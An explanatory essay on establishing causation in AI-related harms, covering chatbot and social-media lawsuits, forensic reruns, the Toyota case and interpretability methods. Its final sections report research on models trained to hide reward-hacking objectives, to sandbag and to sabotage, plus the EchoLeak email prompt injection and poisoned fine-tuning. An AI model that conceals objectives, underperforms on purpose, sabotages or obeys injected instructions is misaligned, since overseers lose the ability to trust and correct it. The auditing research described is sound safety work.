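In admitting these experts, Kuhl ruled only that their methods were sound, because California judges leave the jury to choose between experts' conclusions. The companies cited a 2024 National Academies report, which found that research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist and one of the admitted experts, had called the evidence on well-being "inconclusive" in a 2025 paper she co-wrote. One large study found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being, which corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation in well-being between teenagers. The researchers considered this too small to matter, but Twenge disagreed. Kuhl left all of this for cross-examination, so an investigator cannot cite her ruling as proof that social media is harmful.

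### The trials so far

The first Los Angeles trial ended in March 2026 with a verdict for a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Judge Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) welcomed both this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before.

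In a later case, Kuhl allowed the companies to present evidence of other possible causes of a plaintiff's harm, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Such evidence is painful for plaintiffs, but an expert can't rule out a cause without examining it. The second trial produced no verdict. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported in November that Snap had settled after jury selection began and that the other companies had already settled.

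School districts are suing the same companies in federal court. In February 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block six experts on disruption and costs in schools, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*. On 30 March she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) described this as stopping the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children. Defence lawyers have criticised her approach to the plaintiffs' experts. An article described by the law firm Hollingsworth LLP argues that, contrary to the federal rule on expert testimony, she admitted experts who stretched general research too far and did not tie it to particular features.

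### How far a chatbot resembles a ranking algorithm

A ranking algorithm chooses which posts a user sees, and a chatbot writes its own replies. Both adapt to the user, so an expert could mistake the material an unhappy teenager receives for the cause of the unhappiness. In lawsuits over both, plaintiffs also blame designs that keep people engaged.

Who wrote the words matters a good deal to an expert. US law protects platforms from liability for posts by other people, so the social media plaintiffs had to blame the design. Their experts relied on studies that found harm regardless of the content. Bloomberg Law reported that at a hearing in October 2025, Meta's lawyer said one plaintiff was not addicted to Facebook, which also has notifications and endless scroll, and argued that this was because she was not addicted to its content. At most, this shows that the features alone were not enough,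 since the addiction might have needed both the features and the content. With a chatbot, an expert can often point to a particular reply and ask how it affected the person who read it.

The general evidence is weaker for chatbots. Cingel could draw on fifteen years of social media research. Kuhl also let experts treat the platforms as a group because their features were similar, and Christakis compared the platforms to cigarette brands. A company can change a chatbot's behavior overnight, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so a study of one version may not apply to the next.

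Experts on chatbots would also need to be careful about combining harms, because evidence that chatbots worsen delusions, for example, would not establish that they cause suicide. Kuhl allowed the social media experts to group several kinds of mental harm because the plaintiffs alleged a wide range of them. But in an earlier case about taking the painkiller acetaminophen during pregnancy, a federal court rejected experts who pooled autism, attention disorders and other conditions.

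### The lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family says that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Law360 reports that Bowen Wan's parents are also suing OpenAI over her death, accusing ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

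Wan's case is the easiest for a causation expert. Neurologists know that stopping an anti-seizure drug can bring on fatal seizures, so general causation is not in serious doubt. Blood taken after her death might show how much lamotrigine was still in her body. For Hill and Works, an expert would have to show that conversations can bring on or worsen psychosis, and then that they did so here, rather than being a sign of an illness already under way.

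Habib's case may be the hardest. His lawyers stress that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. This makes some other explanations less likely, but teenagers often hide distress, and a police inquiry into a death is not a psychiatric assessment. An expert would need to trace how his thinking changed over the three months of conversations and compare it with what he told other people during that time.

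Specialists usually reconstruct a dead person's state of mind through a **psychological autopsy**, which draws on records and interviews with people who knew them. Researchers in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. It can reveal an undiagnosed depression, a recent loss or an earlier attempt. Chat logs should make it more accurate because they record what the person wrote at the time, whereas grief can affect relatives' memories and some relatives have a stake in a lawsuit. The logs are still an imperfect guide to the person's state of mind, since people may role-play with a chatbot or tell it things they don't mean.

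Investigators conducting a psychological autopsy cannot observe what would have happened without the chatbot. They can at most compare how the person was doing before and after certain conversations and look for suicide plans that existed beforehand. Courts have sometimes accepted stronger claims about causation. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeals court upheld a psychiatrist's testimony that a 17-year-old girl's relationship with her mother was a substantial cause of the girl's suicide, although the psychiatrist had never met the girl.

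That same year a related method failed badly. After an explosion killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa*, FBI analysts studied the life of one of the dead and concluded that he had caused it on purpose. Most of the psychologists Congress consulted rejected the analysis. Engineers then showed that ramming the powder too hard could have set it off, and the Navy apologised to the sailor's family. The analysts had considered only the man's personality and not the machinery. An expert on a chatbot death who read only the chats could make the reverse mistake and overlook causes in the person's life.

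No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a specialist may testify that a chatbot caused a suicide or psychosis. The first ruling could come from the coordinated cases in San Francisco, which Tech Justice Law expects its new lawsuits to join.

### What clinicians' reports show about AI devices

Doctors and nurses are often the first to suspect that an AI medical device has harmed someone. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and injuries involving devices, and clinicians may report voluntarily. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the reported event in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell.

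About two-thirds of the reports had enough information to judge only whether the AI might have been involved, which is far short of showing that it caused harm. A clinician can describe the patient, the alert and the treatment. The report would also need the software version and the data it received, which a clinician at the bedside often cannot see.

The number of reports is a poor guide to how dangerous a device is. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices, and more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. People probably failed to recognise or report problems with the others, since it is hard to believe that those devices almost never went wrong.

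In *More than algorithms* (2023), an earlier study of 266 reports, Lyell and colleagues found that most reports described a problem with the device itself. Problems with how people used the device were much rarer but about four times as likely to have led to harm, and neither physicians nor engineers are necessarily trained to analyse these problems of use.

### People who study use, and people who do the work

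**Human-factors specialists** study how people work with machines, including what they notice, when they trust an alert and how long they take to react. They can help with the response link in the hospital case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to below 50%.

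After a real misdiagnosis, such an experiment makes it plausible that a wrong suggestion misled the radiologist, but it can't show that the radiologist would have read that scan correctly alone. A human-factors specialist would want to know what the radiologist looked at, in what order, and whether they had formed a view before seeing the suggestion.

Some of the most useful knowledge comes from people with no credentials in the subject. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain brought down radioactive caesium from Chernobyl in 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination in sheep to fall within weeks, and restricted sales only for that long. They had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid, peaty soils of the fells, it stayed available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. The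 last restrictions ended in 2012.

The farmers could not have measured caesium, but they knew things the scientists had overlooked. When scientists penned sheep on small plots to test whether a mineral would reduce contamination, the farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given. Collins and Evans count such farmers as contributory experts without certificates, because they could manage sheep on those hills.

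A nurse may know that staff silence a sepsis alert every night because it goes off whenever someone enters a blood pressure reading late. A driver may know that a car's assistance system brakes at the shadow of a certain bridge. An investigator who interviews only managers and engineers could miss both facts. But the nurse can't tell from one ward's unreliable alert why the model fails, or whether it fails elsewhere.

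The farmers' views on cause also needed checking. Many suspected that some of the caesium came from a reactor fire at the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. Scientists at first insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, but later accepted that about half came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 Sellafield fire. The farmers were right to doubt the official account, but scientists had to measure caesium isotopes in the laboratory to find out how much came from elsewhere.

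The same problem arises when users testify in court. At the October 2025 hearing, Kuhl asked whether lay people may testify that social media caused their own mental health problems, and what would distinguish those who had seen a doctor from those who had not. Meta's lawyer said that only an expert could identify a medical cause. Users are often the best witnesses to what they read, felt and did next, but they are less reliable about why they felt or acted as they did. In one experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

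## What software and machine-learning engineers can establish

Engineers are well placed to find out why a system produced a harmful output, provided somebody saved the right records. They can rerun the chatbot's side of the conversations that preceded a patient's breakdown hundreds of times, whereas a doctor couldn't ethically repeat those conversations with the patient.

Schneider and Breitinger, whom Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite, split the engineer's task in two. The engineer first asks whether the event was an AI system's doing at all, and then what set the system off. The first question is easy to skip. If money leaves a client's account without permission, it may have been moved by the firm's AI assistant, an employee with the same login, or an ordinary payments program with a bug.

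### Saving the evidence

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, starting with whatever disappears soonest:

1. Memory on the chips that run the model
2. The full text the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents
3. Messages in transit between the system and its tools
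4. Working memory of the surrounding software
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The store of documents the system searches
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its long-term memory
8. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets
9. The training data and the records of how the developer made the model

New requests have almost always overwritten the first item. The second is usually lost when the request ends, unless the system logs it. It matters far more, because nobody can rerun an event without knowing what the model received.

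Logs can also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI stored nothing. An engineer's first job may therefore be to ask the provider to stop deleting records. Engineers also need to save outside material. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on insurance for AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, points out that a web page whose hidden text hijacked an agent may have changed or vanished by the time anyone investigates.

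The weights and training data last much longer and are often the best evidence of where a fault came from. But the developer usually holds them, so the people harmed can seldom get access to them.

### Reconstructing the event

Once the records are preserved, the engineer works out what happened and in what order. Ezell and colleagues want logs from every component, because an agent also includes the code around the model, which passes it instructions, runs its tools and filters its answers. If that code cuts off an error message before the model receives it, the model will seem careless to anyone who reads only its log.

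The table gives their three groups of causes, with an example of each and the records that could test it:

| Group | Example | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: training data, training methods, standing instructions, surrounding code | In May 2025, a changed instruction led xAI's chatbot Grok to raise "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Standing instructions, change logs, logs of each component |
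| Contextual factors: the task, the tools, the information available | A customer-service agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests blocks it from the order history | User's prompts, retrieved material, tool versions and error messages |
| Cognitive errors: faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans a duplicate | Reasoning traces, answers and actions |

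Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for visible faults in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can contain a false assumption that explains an error, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

The engineer also has to identify the exact version of the model. A product name isn't enough, because GPT-4o kept its name after the April 2025 update. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record linking an output to the version, settings and documents that produced it. Without such a record, an outsider who tests the model today has to assume that it is the same version that caused the harm.

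### Rerunning it

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. Because a single rerun proves very little, the engineer restores the original version and settings, reruns the event many times and counts how often the harmful output appears. The engineer then changes one component, leaves the rest alone and counts again.

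Long conversations are harder to rerun. If the chatbot gives a different third answer in the rerun, the user's recorded fourth message may no longer make sense. Engineers usually keep the real transcript up to the harmful reply and rerun only that reply, but this can miss a component that contributed to the harm earlier in the conversation. Agents are harder still, because a test should not move real money. The engineer has to substitute a fake payment tool that returns the recorded responses, and invent a response whenever the agent does something new.

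In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy's chatbot told a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and the customer's liver failed. The chatbot searches the pharmacy's documents before it answers, and its log shows that it had retrieved an out-of-date dosing sheet. An engineer reruns the customer's question 200 times on the chatbot as deployed and 200 times with the sheet removed.

The dangerous answer appears in 30 of the 200 runs with the sheet, a rate of 15%. It appears in 2 of the 200 runs without it, a rate of 1%. Allowing for chance, the 95% interval for the first rate is 10.7% to 20.6%, and for the second 0.3% to 3.6%. The share of dangerous answers that depended on the sheet is:

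(0.15 − 0.01) / 0.15 ≈ 0.93

This is the formula for the probability of causation again, with a relative risk of 15. The 93% is rough because it relies on only two dangerous answers in the second set of runs, and its 95% interval is about 72% to 98%. Even 72% is well above one half, so the engineer can say that, more likely than not, the chatbot would not have given the dangerous answer without the sheet.

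The chatbot's 85% rate of safe answers across runs, which the pharmacy might cite in its defense, doesn't help much in establishing what caused the dangerous answer this customer received. The rate would matter to a regulator deciding how dangerous the chatbot is.

Other causes can account for more than the remaining 7% of dangerous answers. Suppose the engineer puts the sheet back and instead deletes an instruction telling the chatbot to keep its answers short. The dangerous answer now appears in 10 of 200 runs, so 67% of dangerous answers depended on the instruction. The two shares add up to 160% because at least 60% of the dangerous answers needed both the sheet and the instruction. Each is a but-for cause of those answers, so the pharmacy could have prevented them by fixing either one.

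The result also depends on which comparison the engineer chooses. If the engineer removes the old sheet, the search may fetch the next document on the list, which could be better or worse. If the customer accuses the pharmacy of failing to update its documents, the fairer test is to replace the old sheet with the current one.

Changing one component at a time can also miss faults that appear only when two changes are combined, as may have happened with GPT-4o. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten components, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, or 204,800 runs at 200 runs each. Engineers have to use the logs to choose the combinations most likely to have caused the fault.

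To tell whether a fault lay with the model's developer or with the company that built a product on it, Trout and colleagues suggest that an insurer could rerun the prompts on the model without the product's surrounding code. If the model makes the same mistake, the fault was probably in the model already. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, because the product may merely have exposed a weakness in the model that a few plain prompts did not reveal.

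If the harmful output never appears in testing, the engineer still can't rule it out. With no dangerous answers in 200 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations.

All these tests only examine the chatbot's output. They can't show that the customer followed its advice, that the customer would otherwise have taken a safe dose, or that the extra painkiller destroyed the customer's liver. If the customer's behaviour and the medical link each had a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.93 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.46, and the customer would narrowly fail to prove causation despite the strong replay result.

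### What each level of access permits

The pharmacy's engineer could run these tests because the pharmacy held the documents, the instructions and the logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun set out what investigators can do with more access or less:

| Stage | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and training settings, as well as logs | Logs, instructions, stored documents, records of tool use | Inputs, outputs and timing; anything else depends on the provider |
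| Preservation | Digital fingerprints of weights and datasets, saved copies of the model | Dated copies of documents, logs and settings | Dated transcripts and the version number the provider reports |
| Analysis | Trace an output to training examples; compare weights with a clean version | Match logs with one another; rerun the parts within reach | Try new inputs; build an imitation of the model and study that |
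| Reporting | A detailed causal account, which may be hard to explain to a court | A partial account, stated as probabilities | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence |

In one invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The assistant runs on another company's model, searches a store of documents, and can move money if its requests pass certain checks. Somebody may have planted bad examples in the data used to fine-tune the model, altered a stored document, or hidden instructions in text the assistant read. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be the cause.

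The firm's engineers, who have grey-box access, find that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. These findings weaken two explanations but can't establish what is wrong with the model. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. An outside regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant steers clients systematically, but not whether the cause is in the model or its inputs. The regulator also learns that the provider has already updated the model.

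The example is neater than a real case would be. The provider's finding gets "high confidence" even though Dehghantanha and Homayoun are cautious about evidence from inside a model. The provider is also investigating its own product. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

In practice, access also doesn't fit neatly into three levels. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the standing instructions. Someone with the entire source code can still lack the one log that would settle the question, as happened to the engineers who investigated Toyota.

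### The Toyota dispute

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, software and a motor. Drivers later reported that their cars had sped up on their own. By 2010 Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick. Members of Congress asked whether the electronics were also to blame, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) brought in engineers from NASA.

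NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists a team of more than 30 specialists, including a research psychologist. The team had unrestricted access to the design and source code, and searched more than 280,000 lines of code. They also tested six cars bought from owners who had complained, and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference. They identified two ways the electronics could in theory open the throttle without leaving an error code. One required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. The other required a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system failed to detect, but the team found no path in the code that would trigger such a malfunction.

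The team concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described. They added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood dropped this caution when he announced the results in February 2011. The US Department of Transportation's *U.S. Department Of Transportation Releases Results From NHTSA-NASA Study Of Unintended Acceleration* quotes him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

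Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into devices, examined the source code for people suing Toyota and reached a different conclusion. One of their cases concerned Jean Bookout, whose 2005 Camry sped down an Oklahoma freeway off-ramp and crashed in September 2007. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

The Camry's engine computer ran several programs, called tasks. One of them, which Barr called "Task X", controlled the throttle angle and ran the cruise control, according to *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a summary of his testimony posted to an engineers' mailing list. Barr found that the software's working memory could overflow and overwrite neighbouring data. If this corruption stopped Task X, the throttle could stay open and some safety features could stop working. Barr wrote in a blog post, reprinted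 in Benjaminson (2014), that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for but not found.

At the October 2013 trial, Barr told the jury that a software malfunction had caused the crash. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) reported that he also said Bookout had not pressed the wrong pedal. A second software expert, Philip Koopman, testified about the system's safety design. The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that had long criticised Toyota and NHTSA, noted that Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could consider punitive damages.

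An engineer who reviewed Barr's testimony and slides argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) that they did not withstand technical scrutiny. The engineer disclosed that several car makers had hired his company since he did the review.

#### What the federal court allowed

That same October, James Selna, a federal judge in California, ruled on many of the same questions in Ida St. John's case. She had been waiting at a stop sign in Georgia in 2009 when, she said, her 2005 Camry shot forward as she lifted her foot off the brake. It crossed a school's grounds and hit a brick column. She died in 2012. Her estate's doctor said that her crash injuries had contributed to her death. Toyota called his opinion speculative because he could not say how much they had contributed and had not considered a later fall.

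Carl Muckenhirn, one of the estate's experts, had found what the experts called the "full-throttle bug". He said that under certain conditions it would move the throttle from 6.5 degrees, close to idle, to 84 degrees, fully open. He admitted that he could have tested this but had not. Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp*, excluded all testimony about the bug. Selna had already struck out Barr's report on it, which OC Weekly said was four months late.

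Selna was more lenient about faults that no one could reproduce. One expert counted more than 16 million possible combinations of stopped tasks, and the Camry kept no record of software failures. Selna held that the experts could not be blamed for "failing to test the untestable". He let Barr explain how tasks stop and what might follow, but did not let him testify that a stopped task had caused St. John's crash, because no expert had closed the gap between "mere possibility and a reasonable certainty of cause".

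Selna still let the claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed to trial. Georgia law did not require the estate to name a specific defect, and no single expert had to prove every step.

Selna also separated engineering from facts about the driver. He did not let Barr testify that St. John had pressed the correct pedal, because Barr had no personal knowledge of it. One safety feature would have worked only if she had taken all pressure off the brake for about a fifth of a second. Nobody had asked her about so brief a release while she was alive, so Selna let Barr testify that the feature might not have engaged.

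#### Why competent engineers disagreed

NASA and Barr disagreed partly because they had access to different information, though both had the source code. An engineer who relies on a wrong description of a part can reason well and still reach the wrong answer. NASA's engineers listed error-correcting memory among the protections against corrupted data. Dunn, in *Toyota's killer firmware*, reports that Toyota had claimed the Camry's main processor had such memory when it did not.

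Neither side had a record of what the software was doing before a crash, and NASA noted that no tool existed to capture one. Barr could show how a Camry might fail, but he had no record to check whether Bookout's had.

NASA and Koopman were also answering different questions. NASA looked for a defect that would open the throttle by itself, leave no error code and match the complaints. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) objected that this was too narrow, because drivers had described many other kinds of unintended acceleration. Koopman objected to the design, in which signals from both pedal sensors passed through one converter on one chip, so a single fault there could make two false readings agree. Engineers who design safety-critical systems assume that such a part may fail in any way, and they design around it. That is a good rule for building cars, but it doesn't show that the part failed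 in a particular car.

NASA and the Oklahoma jury also applied different standards of proof. NASA wanted a fault it could demonstrate, while the jury only had to decide what was more likely than not and could combine the code with other evidence. Koopman (2014) describes 150 feet of skid marks, which he took to mean that the throttle was open while Bookout was braking.

Barr's work seems to me to leave LaHood's flat denial untenable, because

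 it identified a way for the software to fail that the denial ruled out. The evidence that the software failed in Bookout's car is weaker, and it depends as much on the skid marks as on the code. There is also little sign that such failures were common. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints as Toyota's models switched to electronic throttles, but did find a rise when the problem was in the news. Voluntary complaints are a poor measure of how often anything happens, so this is only modest evidence.

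Selna's distinction between testable and untestable faults should matter for AI. The Camry's corrupted memory was gone, but an engineer who has a chatbot's inputs and the right version of the model can usually rerun the event. An expert who blames a retrieved document without removing it, rerunning the model, and counting again would be in Muckenhirn's position. If the provider has retired the model and kept no copy, the expert would have a better excuse for not testing.

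### Which engineer for which incident

The *St. John* experts also show how narrow engineering knowledge can be. Selna let Nigel Jones, a software expert, explain how tasks stop, but not how Toyota's safety features might have failed, because Jones's deposition showed he did not know those features. The estate tried to exclude Toyota's expert Ashish Arora, arguing that he was an electrical engineer with no software background. Selna admitted him because he had studied and worked with both programming languages used in the Camry.

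AI incidents call for at least four kinds of engineering skill. People who **train models** know how data and feedback shape behaviour. They are the right experts when the fault is in the model itself, as with GPT-4o's flattery or a lending model that wrongly rejects applicants from one district. They can compare successive versions and sometimes retrain a small model without the suspect data, but they may know nothing about how a particular hospital or bank has set the model up.

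People who run deployed systems know about logs, software releases, document searches and connections between programs. They can investigate problems such as the pharmacy's dosing sheet, Grok's changed instruction, or a sepsis alert that comes late because a correctly working model received the laboratory's results late.

**Embedded-software engineers** work on devices with little memory and strict timing, such as cars, infusion pumps and robots. Someone who has only run models in data centres might not think to check for the memory overflow that Barr found. Investigating a crash that involves a driver-assistance system may require two experts, one to explain why the model failed to recognise a pedestrian and another to explain why the brakes responded late.

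**Security engineers** look for deliberate manipulation. They should be involved whenever a system has acted on text from a stranger or done something outside its permissions. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues found that the public notices left out what an investigator would need to work out why the assistant had followed the instructions. Security engineers can be too quick to blame an attacker, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of causes includes a system that did harm while working exactly as its makers built it.

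An investigator often can't tell at the start which of these skills the investigation will need. It makes sense to call the engineer who runs deployed systems first, because logs may disappear within weeks, while the weights and training data will probably still exist when a training specialist arrives.

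## What interpretability researchers can establish

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model got from its input to a harmful answer. Engineers can rerun the model to show that the answer depended on a particular document or instruction, but not how the model used it. Interpretability researchers are most useful when two explanations fit the same logs and reruns.

In another invented case, a customer tells the pharmacy's chatbot that he has cirrhosis and asks for the strongest dose of a painkiller he can take. The chatbot recommends the full adult dose, which is too much for a damaged liver. An engineer reruns the conversation 200 times, and the chatbot recommends the full dose in 186 runs. When the engineer deletes the sentence about cirrhosis and repeats the test, it recommends the full dose in 190. The customer's warning evidently made almost no difference, but the reruns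 don't show why. The model may have failed to connect cirrhosis with the dose, or it may have made the connection and gone along with his request anyway. The developer would fix the first fault by teaching the model more medicine, and the second by training it to be less compliant.

### Reading an internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Researchers call these numbers **activations**. A **probe** is a simple classifier that looks for one kind of information in them. The researcher collects activations from many conversations, some of which describe liver disease making a dose unsafe, and finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

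score = *w* · *h* + *b*

is high when the activations *h* come from those conversations and low otherwise. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

A high score on the customer's message would suggest that this version of the model had the relevant information while processing the message. Because this is only a correlation, the model may not have used the information, and the probe may have learned to detect something else that accompanied it in the examples, such as a worried tone.

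A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rewrite any list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any given word. Researchers or other AI models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An active "liver disease" feature is the same kind of evidence as a high probe score, with the added risk that the label is wrong.

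A newer tool describes a model's activations in sentences instead of labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions are easy to read but often contain invented details. For example, a description produced for a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than specifics, so an expert who quotes one vivid phrase from a description to a jury is probably quoting its least reliable part.

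### Changing an internal state

To test whether an internal state caused an answer, the researcher has to change the state and see whether the answer changes. One way is **steering**, which adds a pattern *v* to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the pattern. In the cirrhosis case, suppose a feature associated with going along with requests is active, and suppressing it reduces the number of runs that give the full dose from 186 of 200 to 60. Suppressing a random pattern of the same size reduces it only to 184. By the formula the engineer used for the dosing sheet, about 68% of the dangerous answers depended on the feature. If a probe also finds the information about his liver, it looks more likely that the model went along with the request than that it lacked the information.

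This is a tested cause, but only for this version of the model and this message. It is not yet the but-for cause a court needs, because a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had acted differently, for example by rewarding agreement less during training. Suppressing one feature does not show how a model trained that way would have answered, because that model would differ in many other respects.

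Steering can also push a model into a state that no real conversation would produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. In another, more convincing experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers altered the internal state so that its description read "penalty" instead of "reward", the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. Since the edit added nothing about odd numbers, it had probably altered a reason for the answer and not just the answer.

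### Tracing an answer through the model and back to its training

Circuit tracing maps the steps between a prompt and an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a calculation tool on a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Someone who read only the log might conclude that the model had ignored the tool or lied about using it. The researchers drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to one answer. It indicated that the model had already computed a number ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result.

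An attribution graph covers one answer to one prompt. Its links are estimates of causal influence, so a careful researcher would test them by suppressing the early result and checking whether the model outputs 492.

Researchers use **training-data attribution** to investigate which training examples made an output more likely. In principle, the developer could retrain the model without each example in turn and compare the results. This would be far too expensive for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically. The result applies to one training run and one output, and it remains an estimate until somebody retrains the model without the suspect examples.

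Researchers can also find a likely cause through a less formal search. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka, and it still did so when researchers changed the word to "champagne". Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while the answers were left in the original language. This made their explanation much more likely, though only retraining without those examples would test it directly.

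### Blind tests with a planted answer

After a real incident, researchers have no known answer to check their findings against, so they test their methods on models in which colleagues have deliberately planted a fault. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the biases of its reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that there were 52 biases and that some auditors failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

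Three out of four is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how much the internal tools helped. One technique the study introduced doesn't require access to the model's internals. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message, which may contain information it has learned to withhold when answering as the assistant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better evidence for internal tools. They gave the same model to AI agents, and agents with descriptions of its activations found the root of the problem more often than agents without them, and could do so without seeing the training data.

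The 2025 game also had no harmless models, so it could not measure false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. With up to 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one underperformer and accused all three harmless models. Probes for deception gave better evidence than transcripts and identified one underperformer, but the distracting habits caused false alarms. In a second round, the auditors could also retrain the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

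Auditors did much better in an easier game that relied on the models' behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An Anthropic researcher read transcripts from an automated testing agent and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. A perfect score on five models is still weak evidence of reliability, since an auditor who is right 55% of the time would get one about once in twenty attempts.

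### Whether internal tools beat plain questioning

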